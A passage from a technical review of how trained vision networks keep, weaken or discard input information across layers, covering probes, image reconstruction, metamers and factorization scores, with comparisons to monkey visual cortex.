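| OpenCLIP | Matching images with their captions | Rises, then falls |
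| AIMv2 | Predicting content piece by piece | Collapses within the first 10% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of an image | Still rising at the last layer |

The result for MAE makes sense because orientation is relevant to its task, since a network can hardly fill in missing edges without knowing their orientation. This reasoning does not explain the result for AIMv2, which also learns by prediction. Model size made little difference within most families. AIMv2 was again the exception, and it was the only family whose larger versions were wider but no deeper.

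The 0.95 figure is good evidence that a falling similarity score doesn't mean orientation information has been lost. It is weaker evidence that training preserves this information, because Mohan and colleagues give an untrained baseline for the tuning of individual units but not for the probe. Gratings also vary in very little besides orientation, so few other features compete with it, and an untrained transformer might score nearly as well. The unit measurements do suggest some loss, since individual units in the deep layers of one OpenCLIP model were less selective for orientation after training than with random weights.

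### Orientation in monkeys and convolutional networks

Orientation can also be read from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, which lies at the end of the monkey's object-recognition pathway and has two parts, TEO and TE. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, scanned two monkeys as they looked at gratings tilted 45° one way or the other. For each brain area, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two orientations apart, where guessing would score 50 per cent, and compared its accuracy with results from shuffled labels.

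| Area, from early to late | Monkey R | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| V3 | 57.5% (not significant) | 63.2% |
| V4 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TEO | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| TE | 59.9% | 59.4% |

In three areas outside this pathway, accuracy was never significantly above chance. The scores are modest, but each measurement in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so we can infer little from them about how much information the neurons carry.

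Karami and colleagues then examined the second-to-last layer of several convolutional networks that resemble the primate visual system. They measured how differently each unit responded to the two gratings, not how well a probe could tell the gratings apart. The average difference was 0.18 for units that responded to faces, bodies and objects, and 0.14 for units that responded to only one of these categories. In monkey IT, too, the sites that responded to all three categories had the most information about orientation.

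Four networks, including ResNet-50, differed from the other models on a related measure, the influence of earlier layers on these units. Karami and colleagues attribute the difference to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, although one of the four, Inception-v4, doesn't have them. They suggest that residual connections push successive representations into orthogonal subspaces and so remove low-level features from the higher layers. The claim about removal is doubtful, because moving a feature into an orthogonal subspace doesn't remove it. Vision transformers also have residual connections, yet Mohan and colleagues could read orientation at every depth they tested.

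### True labels in networks that memorised false ones

A more extreme test is to train a network on wrong labels and check whether the correct ones can still be decoded from its activations. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, randomly reassigned the labels of some training images and trained networks until most had memorised nearly all of these labels. For each class, their probe finds the subspace that contains most of the variation in that class's activations. It then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations.

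In one experiment, researchers randomly redrew 80 per cent of the labels of handwritten digits. The network then classified only 32 per cent of new digits correctly, but a probe built from the same corrupted labels reached about 83 per cent on the network's best layer. Five other kinds of probe gave broadly similar results across the networks tested. However, the true label was still relevant to the task. A random draw sometimes gives back the original label, so about 28 per cent of the labels were still correct, compared with about 8 per cent for each wrong digit.

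Ketha and Ramaswamy redrew every training label at random, so the true digit no longer helped to predict the label. The network's accuracy on new digits fell to 9.8 per cent, which is chance. A probe that used the true labels, applied to the last hidden layer, still scored 95 per cent. The result was much weaker on harder images. For a network trained on photographs from 100 categories, the corresponding probe reached only 4 per cent.

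Random networks also did well in this test, as other probing work suggests they would. But with true labels, the probe did better on the trained network than on the random one in at least one layer of every model, so training on noise had not erased the true classes and had often made them easier to read. One reason may be that a network has to distinguish individual images to memorise an arbitrary label for each. Details that identify the digit help with that, so they are more relevant to the task than they first appear.

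### What a probe leaves undecided

A good probe score shows that n is linearly readable, but it doesn't show how much of the layer's variance n accounts for. A probe reads n perfectly from both the layer (3s, n) and the layer (s, 3n), although n accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in the first and 90 per cent in the second.

The score also doesn't measure the angle between n and s, so orthogonal and strongly entangled coding can score nearly the same. Take the toy layer h = a·s·u + b·n·v + noise, with a = b = 1 and a noise level of 0.1. If u and v are perpendicular, the best linear probe for n has an R² of 0.99. If they are only 30° apart, R² is still 0.96, because the probe's weights can cancel most of s. The next layer may not cancel n in the same way when it reads s. If it projects onto u, n adds or subtracts 0.87, leaving a signal of only 0.13 whenever s and n have opposite signs.

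A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a mismatch between measurement and claim in which researchers measure whether a concept is linearly readable and report that the network computes it. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's fully corrupted network, the digit was readable with 95 per cent accuracy while the network's answers were at chance. To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers have to change the activations while the network runs.

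A probe's failure is even harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly, as it does in the layer (s, s·n). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a practical case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Averaging over image positions, as Mohan and colleagues did, could also hide a feature that the separate positions still encode.

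A nonlinear probe is therefore worth trying, but no probe score, however low, can show that a feature has been deleted. The probe may have too few units or too little training data to find the code. Jaffe and colleagues found distractors harder to decode in later layers, but the lower accuracy could mean that the signal has weakened, that other activity now masks it, or that its code has changed.

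## How much of the input can be reconstructed from a late layer?

Researchers can try to reconstruct the whole input from a layer's activations. This can reveal details that nobody thought to probe for, since a probe only tests for a variable chosen in advance. In image networks, reconstruction works well from early and middle layers. Reconstructions from the last layers are blurry or wrong in places, but they often still show colour and rough position.

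### Three ways to reconstruct an image

Researchers can search for an image that fits the activations, train a decoder, or sample many images that fit.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a search. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of an image x by gradient descent to reduce

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x)

Here Φ₀ is the layer's response to the original photograph and Φ(x) is its response to x, so the fraction measures how much the two responses differ. The term R(x) penalizes unnatural images, such as those with extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

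Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder network to predict the image from the activations. The decoder minimises the squared pixel error, so its best prediction is the average of the natural images that could have produced those activations. The average is sharp where these images agree and blurry where they differ.

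A sampler returns several images for the same activations. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and conditions it on a network's last feature map before pooling. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) notes that some methods built on generative models return only a single image.

For the toy input (s, 3n), the three methods give different results if the layer is (s, 0). A search can return any second number, because every choice produces the same activations. A trained decoder returns the average, (s, 0), and a sampler returns (s, 3) or (s, −3) with equal probability. If the layer is (3s, n), all three methods can recover the input exactly.

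Searching for an input that reproduces the activations and training a decoder can give different answers when the layer shrinks n, as in (s, 0.01n). If s and n are each 1 or −1, reversing the sign of n changes these activations by only 0.02, about 2 per cent of their length. A search that stops at a mismatch of 5 per cent may therefore return the wrong n, while a decoder can learn to recover n by multiplying the second number by 100.

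### Colour and position in AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a version of AlexNet for 100 photographs. They measured the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs' activations. With their preferred penalties, the mismatch was 10.0 per cent at the first layer and 8.5 per cent at the last.

These figures make the last layer look slightly easier to invert, but its reconstructions were much worse. Reconstructions from the first few layers nearly matched the original photograph, whereas those from the last layers showed a flamingo several times at different positions and sizes. The mismatch is low because it compares activations, not pixels, so it shows only that the search found an image with nearly the same activations in that layer as the original.

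Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered more from nearly the same network. Their decoder reproduced colours and the rough positions of objects even from the last layer, whereas the search had failed to recover either from the higher layers. When they changed the hue of a red apple to green or blue, the decoder reproduced the new colour. It relied mostly on the scores of classes with low predicted probabilities, and much less on the five largest activations.

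Colour may have only a small effect on the last layer, as n does in (s, 0.01n), which would explain both results. In that case, AlexNet attenuates colour without deleting it. Colour is also partly relevant to the task, because changing the apple's hue affected how the network classified it.

### Detail that comes from the decoder

A decoder can supply details that the layer lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on hand-designed descriptions of edges, computed from greyscale images. These descriptions contain no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly because they had learned which colours usually go with which shapes. The decoders left some people grey and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

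Suppose that s and n, each +1 or −1, agree in 90 per cent of images. A layer that outputs (s, 0) has deleted n, but a decoder can still predict n as 0.8s, which explains 64 per cent of the variance in n. This prediction has the wrong sign in the other 10 per cent of images, so those are the ones to use when testing whether the layer kept n. The blue apple is convincing because knowledge of ordinary apples would not suggest blue.

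Powerful image generators make the problem worse. *BrainBits* (2024) examined methods that reconstruct pictures from brain recordings and found that they used relatively little of the recordings. Many of the details came from the generator. It recommends reporting how well the generator scores on its own (a random baseline) and how well it scores with perfectly decoded features (a ceiling). *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) similarly gave generators the target image's true features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The resulting pictures still differed significantly from the targets.

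A realistic reconstruction can therefore be inaccurate. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) gives two scores, FID and LPIPS, for reconstructions from two vision networks, DINOv2 and MAE, and from SD-VAE, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and restore them). FID measures realism by comparing the reconstructions as a group with real images. LPIPS compares each reconstruction with its own original. Lower is better for both.

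| Source of the activations | Realism (FID) | Difference from the original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 0.255 |

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses FID, a measure of realism, to argue that vision networks preserve enough detail for high-quality reconstruction. However, images reconstructed from DINOv2 features are more realistic than SD-VAE's but less accurate. The argument is strongest for MAE, which does well on both realism and accuracy, but MAE's task is to fill in hidden parts of images, so fine detail is relevant to it.

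*Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) compared all 24 layers of a large DINOv3 model. Reconstruction quality fell from 40.95 decibels at the first layer to 28.09 at the last, so the typical pixel error rose from about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent of the full brightness range. The accuracy of a linear probe for object class rose from 6.5 to 83.6 per cent over the same layers. Each decoder was fitted closely to only a few images, so the pixel errors are probably lower than they would be on new images.

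Other work on this family of models suggests that late layers weaken fine detail. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improved reconstruction by combining the last several layers. *DINO-Tok* (2025) added features from a shallow layer because deep features suppress fine texture.

### How much of its own input does each layer preserve?

When a reconstruction from a late layer is poor, any earlier layer could be responsible, and training need not be the cause. Spiridonov and colleagues examined the layers separately in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to many small, overlapping patches of its input. For each layer, the researchers took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output at that position.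 They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images and calculated

R² = 1 − MSE(X, X̂) / Var(X)

X is the patch, X̂ is its reconstruction, MSE is the mean squared error and Var(X) is the variance of the patches. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder did no better than always predicting the average patch. The score is a form of usable information, so it depends on the decoder. Larger decoders recovered more from layers that had to compress their input.

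In seven of the networks, R² started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. MobileNetV2 fell only to 0.66. EfficientNet-B0 ended at 0.79, up from 0.49 in the layer before.

Compression predicted these scores more consistently than depth did. The rank correlation between effective compression (the ratio of principal components to output channels) and R² was between −0.55 and −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse. In ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, which alternate between different types of layer, depth had no significant correlation with R².

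A layer can lose information because it has too few channels, so a loss alone doesn't show that the network discards what its task doesn't need. If a patch varies in 1,000 independent directions and the layer has 128 output channels, a linear decoder can't recover all 1,000 directions, whatever the task. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights and kept its input patches the same. They did this for the nine networks and for four others trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

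Compared with random weights, training changed the average R² by between −0.103 (AlexNet) and +0.039 (a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10). The change was negative in 10 of the 13 networks, so trained layers usually preserved slightly less of the input than random ones. In four networks it was smaller than 0.01, which the researchers regard as within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder. These averages can hide larger effects. In SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those with larger filters, for an average change of −0.006. Even so, the effect of training was small compared with the drop in R² over depth.

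The information lost across a whole network isn't the sum of the losses in its individual layers, partly because filters read overlapping patches. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 128 channels in and out turns the 1,152 numbers in a patch into 128. But if the filters move one position at a time, the whole output has as many numbers as the whole input, so neighbouring outputs can preserve what one output loses. Residual connections can also carry detail past a layer.

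A high score can be misleading too, because it compares each layer with that layer's own input, not with the original photograph. The last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 but 0.75 when trained on CIFAR-100. Random weights gave almost the same average difference between the two versions, so the difference came from the inputs to the layers. Perhaps the earlier layers of the CIFAR-10 network had already removed more variation, leaving less for the last layer to remove.

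Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same layer widths as AlexNet, adjusting both the AlexNet layers and the decoder to reconstruct images. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer were almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were much better than with the original AlexNet, so layer width doesn't explain most of the loss. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the difference in reconstruction quality as an estimate of the information lost because AlexNet was trained to classify. This may be an overestimate, since an autoencoder also learns to arrange information so that its decoder can read it easily.

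### Recovery from noisy activations

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested how much noise they could add to a layer's activations before the image became unrecoverable. By their definition, any set of activations represents an image if an observer can recover the image from it, whatever input produced the activations.

They added random noise to the activations for 64 photographs, then searched for images that matched the noisy activations. They generated these images with an untrained network, which favours natural-looking results without adding knowledge from other photographs. A reconstruction counted as successful if its correlation with the original pixels was above 0.9. The representation size is the largest amount of noise that still allowed a successful reconstruction, measured as one minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations.

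The table gives the results for VGG19, a network with 16 convolutional layers, and for a control in which the researchers added noise directly to the pixels. The middle column gives the number of values for a 224-by-224-pixel image.

| Noise added to | Number of values | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.15 million | 0.32 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 3.2 million | 0.81 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 1.6 million | 0.78 |
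| Convolutional layer 5 | 0.80 million | 0.73 |
| Convolutional layer 9 | 0.40 million | 0.40 |
| Convolutional layer 13 | 0.10 million | 0.11 |

Recovery from the early layers was very robust to noise. At a disturbance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP gave similar results. But by the ninth convolutional layer of VGG19, the average was only slightly above the pixel control and varied widely between images. At the thirteenth layer, recovery usually failed with even a little noise.

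Onoo and colleagues conclude that networks can form abstract representations without necessarily discarding detail. Their results support this for early and middle layers but not for the last ones. Failed reconstructions from the last layers don't prove that information was lost, because a representation's size reflects its redundancy as well as its content. The pixels contain the whole image, yet they score only 0.32. In the table, the score rises with the number of values, as you would expect if extra activations help to average out the noise. The search can also fail, and with CLIP it was unstable and often produced a single uniform colour.

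### Images that a layer cannot tell apart

Another approach is to look directly for differences that a layer ignores. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural example. They accepted a metamer only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of natural examples and the network assigned the metamer to the same class as the original. If no connections bypass the chosen layer, all later layers match as well.

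People then sorted the metamers of ten image networks into 16 categories. They were less accurate on metamers from later layers and near chance on those from the latest layers, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks were also much harder to recognise when they came from late layers.

The late layers were thus insensitive to more than irrelevant detail, since people could no longer see the object in the picture. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that affect other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation, since images that matched the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

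Metamers are weaker evidence about ordinary photographs. A layer might respond the same way to a photograph of a dog and a particular noise pattern but still distinguish every pair of dog photographs. The responses to metamers also match closely but not exactly, so the layer could still encode the difference weakly. Results depend on the search method as well. Feather and colleagues found that a penalty on abrupt pixel changes made metamers easier to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images much further from the original than metamers. For late layers of standard networks, other networks also recognised these images far more accurately than metamers.

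### Sampling what a layer ignores

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, restricted the comparison to images that resemble the training data. They trained an autoencoder to compress each image into a short code that preserves nearly everything in it. Then they trained an invertible network, which can run in either direction without losing information. Given the layer's activations z, this network converts the image's code into numbers v that describe what z leaves undetermined. Training makes v follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whatever the value of z.

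To find which image properties a layer is invariant to, the researchers keep z fixed, draw several random values of v, run the invertible network backwards and decode each result into an image. Properties that stay the same across the images come from z, and the layer is invariant to those that change. In a face-recognition network, the variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and pose varied more in deeper layers. Glasses remained visible at every layer, although they are irrelevant to a person's identity.

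The clearest result comes from a SqueezeNet that Rombach and colleagues trained to name handwritten digits. The digit and the background had random, independent colours, so both colours were irrelevant to the task. At 20 points during training, they measured how much of the variance in each property a late layer's activations explained. The table gives two of these points.

| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
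|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

Before training, the layer represented mostly the background colour and, to a lesser degree, the digit's colour. By step 36,000, samples from the same activations showed the same digit against varying backgrounds. Rombach and colleagues point out that the network could have kept the colour and separated the digits only in its final classification layer, but it reduced the colour information earlier.

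This is good evidence that training made the network discard an irrelevant variable, because colour was independent of the digit and the untrained network provides a baseline. However, the percentages are not decoding accuracies, as the digit scored only 36.08 per cent even when it stayed the same across samples. The method also can't show whether the network deleted colour or only weakened it, because the samples would still vary in colour if a faint trace remained and the invertible network failed to detect it.

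## How is orthogonal coding measured, and do vision networks show it?

Rombach and colleagues' digit-naming network lost most of its colour information during training, but their method didn't measure the direction in which the remaining colour signal moved the layer's activations. Orthogonal coding is a claim about such directions, so researchers test it by changing one property of an image at a time and comparing how the activations move. In vision networks, training usually makes the directions for different properties more nearly perpendicular than they are with random weights, but some overlap remains, and the same networks also weaken the signals for some properties.

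### The factorization and invariance scores

Lindsey and Issa start with a set of base images and make several versions of each that differ only in one factor, n, such as the background. To calculate var(n), the variance that n causes, they take the variance of each unit's response across the versions of one base image, sum it over all units in the layer and average the sums over the base images.

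Next they find the subspace that the other properties use. Averaging the responses to all versions of a base image largely removes the effect of n, so the averages differ mainly because of everything else. Lindsey and Issa find the principal components of these averages and keep the top ones that together contain 90 per cent of their variance. They then recalculate the variance caused by n using only the part of each response that lies in this subspace. The factorization score is the share of n's variance that lies outside it:

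factorization = 1 − var(n inside the others' subspace) / var(n)

A score of 1 means that n moves the layer only in directions perpendicular to that subspace, and 0 means that n moves it only within the subspace. The invariance score compares var(n) with the total variance from all properties:

invariance = 1 − var(n) / var(all)

This score is close to 1 when n has little effect compared with everything else, so it measures attenuation.

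In the toy layer h = a·s·u + b·n·v + noise, changing n between −1 and 1 moves h a distance b to either side of its average, so var(n) is b². The only other variable, s, moves the layer along u. If θ is the angle between u and v, a share cos²θ of n's variance lies along u. Ignoring the noise, the scores are therefore

factorization = 1 − cos²θ

invariance = 1 − b² / (a² + b²)

The first depends only on the angle and the second only on the sizes of the two effects.

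The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, as Lindsey and Issa acknowledge, and it can hide an overlap. Suppose two properties other than n cause 95 and 5 per cent of the remaining variance, in perpendicular directions. The first direction alone passes the threshold, so the method drops the second. If n changes the layer's activity only along the second direction, its factorization score is 1 even though it overlaps completely with the second property.

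Lindsey and Issa's second version has no threshold. It uses covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of units varies together. If C_n is the covariance matrix when only n changes and C_o is the matrix when the other properties change, then

factorization = 1 − tr(C_n C_o) / √(tr(C_n²) · tr(C_o²))

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace tr(C_n C_o) equals the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, so the fraction is the cosine similarity of the two matrices written out as lists of numbers. In the toy layer it equals cos²θ, and both versions give the same score.

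The principal-component and covariance versions can differ when a variable uses more than one direction. Suppose that the variance of n is spread evenly over a plane and s varies along a single line in that plane. The principal-component version gives n a score of 0.5, because half of its variance lies along the line, and gives s a score of 0, because all of its variance lies in the plane. The covariance version gives both variables 0.29. But in the hidden-overlap example, the covariance version also gives a misleadingly high score of 0.95.

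### Principal angles and cross-condition generalisation

Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of matrices A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB. *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* uses this method to compare the subspaces for stimuli and decisions in neural recordings, with shuffled data as the baseline.

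Principal angles don't reflect how much variance each direction carries. Two different planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero even if activity barely varies along that line. Researchers also have to choose how many directions to include in each subspace. The stimulus subspace in the schema study included components that each explained more than 1 per cent of the variance and together explained at least 70 per cent.

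*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds a test that counts dimensions. If two variables use orthogonal subspaces, their separate effective dimensionalities should add up to the dimensionality of both together. The count must account for variance, because any two different lines span a plane, even if they are only 30° apart. One suitable count is the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For the toy layer with equal effects, the ratio is 2 when the lines are 90° apart and 1.14 when they are 30° apart.

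Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a decoder trained under one condition works under another. For example, a researcher could train a linear decoder to read an object's position on pictures of dogs, then test it on pictures of cars. Lindsey and Issa connect their score to earlier work on "abstract" representations, in which a decoder can read one variable consistently whatever the values of the others. They expect a fully factorized representation to be highly abstract.

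For the toy layer, we can train a decoder for n using only the two stimuli with s = +1. The simplest decoder projects h onto v and sets its threshold halfway between the two projections. When s = −1, the projections relative to that threshold are b − 2a·cos θ and −b − 2a·cos θ. For angles up to 90°, the decoder classifies both stimuli correctly only if b is larger than 2a·cos θ. If a and b are equal, any angle above 60° is enough. If a = 1 and b = 0.05, the angle has to be above 88.6°. A strongly attenuated variable therefore needs almost perfectly orthogonal coding to pass this test.

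The table compares the measures, ignoring noise. The last column gives this decoder's accuracy when s = −1, where chance is 50 per cent.

| Layer | Factorization of n | Invariance to n | Principal angle | Accuracy for n when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1, perpendicular | 1 | 0.5 | 90° | 100% |
| a = 1, b = 0.05, perpendicular | 1 | 0.9975 | 90° | 100% |
| a = b = 1, 30° apart | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30° | 50% |
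| a = 1, b = 0 (n deleted) | undefined | 1 | undefined | 50% |
| (s, s·n) | 1 | 0.5 | 90° | 0% |

The first two rows have the same factorization score, although n is nearly absent from the second. The first and third have the same invariance score, although n interferes with s only in the third. A researcher therefore needs both scores. The generalisation test gives 50 per cent for both strong entanglement and deletion, so it can't distinguish the two.

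The layer (s, s·n) has a factorization score of 1, because n moves the response only along the second axis when s is fixed, and s moves the average response only along the first. But changing the sign of s reverses the direction in which n moves the response, so a decoder for n trained at one value of s is always wrong at the other. Lindsey and Issa state that their score doesn't require any particular arrangement within a variable's subspace. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the variable.

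The invariance score also depends on the images. In the toy layer, doubling the range of n quadruples var(n) and lowers invariance from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the network hasn't changed. Invariance scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same images.

### What score would chance give?

In a large space, most pairs of unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a high factorization score can arise without learning. If a unit vector points in a random direction in D dimensions, its squared coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/D. A k-dimensional subspace therefore captures k/D of the vector's squared length on average. For example, a random 50-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional layer captures 50/2,048, or about 2.4 per cent, of unrelated variance, which gives a factorization score of 0.976.

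Near-orthogonality means little without a chance level to compare it with. *Mining Attribute Subspaces for Efficient Fine-tuning of 3D Foundation Models* (2026) reports approximately orthogonal subspaces for all six pairings of geometry, texture, camera motion and lighting. This result would be notable in a space of ten dimensions but not in one of thousands, where random low-dimensional subspaces are usually close to orthogonal.

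The chance score of 0.976 is only a guide, because its calculation treats activity as equally likely to vary in any of the 2,048 directions, whereas real layers concentrate their variance in far fewer. If a layer's activity were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, a random 50-dimensional subspace within them would capture half of the variance caused by n, and the chance score would be 0.5.

A better chance level comes from the data or the architecture. For the monkey recordings described below, Lindsey and Issa recalculated the score after shuffling the object labels, which preserves the dimensionality of the data. For artificial networks, they used an untrained baseline. Even a score above this baseline is ambiguous, because training may spread activity over more dimensions and so raise factorization for all properties at once. Overlap would still have fallen, but that wouldn't mean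 training had singled out a particular property to keep separate.

### More features than dimensions

A space of D dimensions can contain at most D mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than D features, which researchers call superposition, some of their directions must overlap. Three features in a plane overlap least when they lie along lines 60° apart, which gives each pair a factorization score of 0.75. But any two of the features span the whole plane, so the third has a score of 0 against the other two together.

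In larger spaces, the individual overlaps can be tiny, but they still add up. In principle, 4,096 directions can fit in 2,048 dimensions with most pairs within about a degree of perpendicular. For N directions in D dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to at least N/D − 1 on average, which is 1 here. If all the features varied independently by equal amounts, a decoder that projected onto one feature's direction would pick up as much variance from the other features as from the one it was reading.

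A network can avoid most of this interference if only a few features are present at a time. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that linear probes can correctly read k concepts in every possible combination only if the representation has at least k dimensions, however many values each concept can take. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the probes must fail on some combinations, so they can read every input correctly only if those combinations never occur.

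A network that uses superposition can still code a few chosen properties orthogonally, so a high score for lighting or background doesn't imply that the thousands of untested features are orthogonal too.

### Four scene properties in trained networks

Lindsey and Issa measured both scores on 4,000 computer-generated images of objects placed on natural backgrounds. They took 100 base scenes and made ten versions of each for each of four properties:

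| Property | How the versions of one scene differed |
|---|---|
| Background | Ten randomly chosen backgrounds |
| Object pose | Rotation of up to 90° either way on three axes, plus changes in position and size |
| Camera viewpoint | Crops that kept between 20 and 100 per cent of the image |
| Lighting | Random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue |

The labels are imprecise. "Pose" includes an object's position and size, "viewpoint" doesn't involve changing the viewing angle, and "lighting" doesn't involve moving any light source or shadow.

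The model library included AlexNet and ResNet networks trained to classify objects, as well as self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Some of the self-supervised networks, such as SimCLR and MoCo, learn to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Others learn from tasks such as reconstructing or colouring images. Most of the models were versions of ResNet-50, and the untrained baseline was a ResNet-50 with random weights.

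In the final layer before the output, training consistently raised factorization for all four properties. Invariance typically rose for background and lighting but fell for pose and viewpoint. Training thus appears to reduce the influence of some properties and increase that of others, while separating all four from the rest of the scene.

The viewpoint result is especially interesting in SimCLR and MoCo because their training includes crops and colour changes much like those in the test. Viewpoint in this sense is therefore irrelevant to their training task almost by design. Pose may be partly relevant to an object classifier, since different kinds of objects look different when they turn.

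The fall in invariance needs careful interpretation, however, because the score depends on each property's share of the total variance. For example, an untrained network might have 60 units of variance from the background, 10 from pose and 30 from everything else. If training cuts the background's contribution to 20 and changes nothing else, pose's share rises from 10 to 17 per cent and its invariance score falls from 0.90 to 0.83. A lower score may therefore mean that a property's variance grew or that variance from other sources shrank. Factorization doesn't have this problem, because it divides by the variance that the property itself causes rather than by the total.

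### Does orthogonal coding help a decoder?

Lindsey and Issa tested whether the angle matters using recordings from 128 sites in monkey area V4 and 128 in the later IT cortex. The images showed 64 objects, with pose and background varied independently of object identity. In both areas, factorization of identity from the other properties was higher than with shuffled labels. Factorization and invariance both increased from V4 to IT.

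They then altered the recorded activity to increase the overlap between object identity and everything else. First they calculated the average response to each object and found the principal components of these averages. They found a second set of components for the variation around each average, which comes from pose and background. A rotation, W, turned the first set onto the second. If x is the response to an image and x̄ is the average response to the object in it, the altered response is

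x′ = W·x̄ + (x − x̄)

This moves the average responses but leaves the variation around each one unchanged. The size of the differences between objects and the invariance stay the same, and only the angle between the two kinds of variation changes.

A linear decoder identified objects much less accurately after the rotation, in both V4 and IT. We can see why in the toy layer by setting a = 1 and b = 3 and rotating u until it points along v. The four stimuli then lie on one line, at 4 and −2 for s = +1 and at 2 and −4 for s = −1. No threshold classifies s correctly for more than three of the four, although both variables have the same variance as before.

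This is the study's most direct evidence that orthogonal coding is useful in itself. But the rotation creates an extreme overlap by aligning the directions that best separate objects with those that vary most with pose and background. A rotation to random directions would be a fairer test of how much better the brain does than chance.

A simulation by Lindsey and Issa suggests that the benefit of orthogonality also depends on the amount of training data. They generated ten binary features with added noise and varied the angle between two of them. Entanglement made decoding worse when the decoder had few training examples. In their reply to the reviewers, they acknowledge that the benefit disappears with many examples, but argue that real visual information is so complex that even a much larger number of examples would count as few. This fits the earlier probe calculation, in which a well-trained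 probe lost little accuracy at 30° because it could cancel most of the interference.

### Twelve brain and behaviour datasets

Lindsey and Issa also tested whether networks with higher factorization resemble brains more closely. They used six datasets from macaques and six from humans. In each species, two datasets covered V4, two covered higher visual areas and two covered object-recognition behaviour. For the brain data, they fitted a linear regression from each network's activations to the neural responses and scored how well it predicted them.

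For all four properties, networks that scored higher on factorization were consistently better matches. Invariance to background and lighting also correlated with better matches, but for pose and viewpoint the correlation was about zero or below. The pattern held among ResNet-50 networks alone, and when the researchers measured factorization with natural films instead of generated images. In the films, they treated changes between frames 200 milliseconds apart as the effect of camera or object motion.

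The study's reviewers objected that linear regression can stretch and tilt the activation space, so a network can predict the brain well even if its angles are quite different from the brain's. In response, Lindsey and Issa added comparisons of distance tables, which do depend on the angles, and found similar results. The reviewers also objected that factorization might be a proxy for the number of dimensions a network uses. Lindsey and Issa found that adding factorization to classification accuracy improved predictions of which networks would match the brain data, while adding dimensionality instead hardly improved them.

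The evidence is correlational, as Lindsey and Issa acknowledge. They didn't train a network to have higher factorization and check whether it became more like a brain. They also describe their choice of properties as somewhat arbitrary and note that their scores don't show how a property is coded within its subspace. The scores could be similar whether each neuron responds to one property, each property has its own region of cortex, or every neuron responds to a mixture.

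### Shape and category

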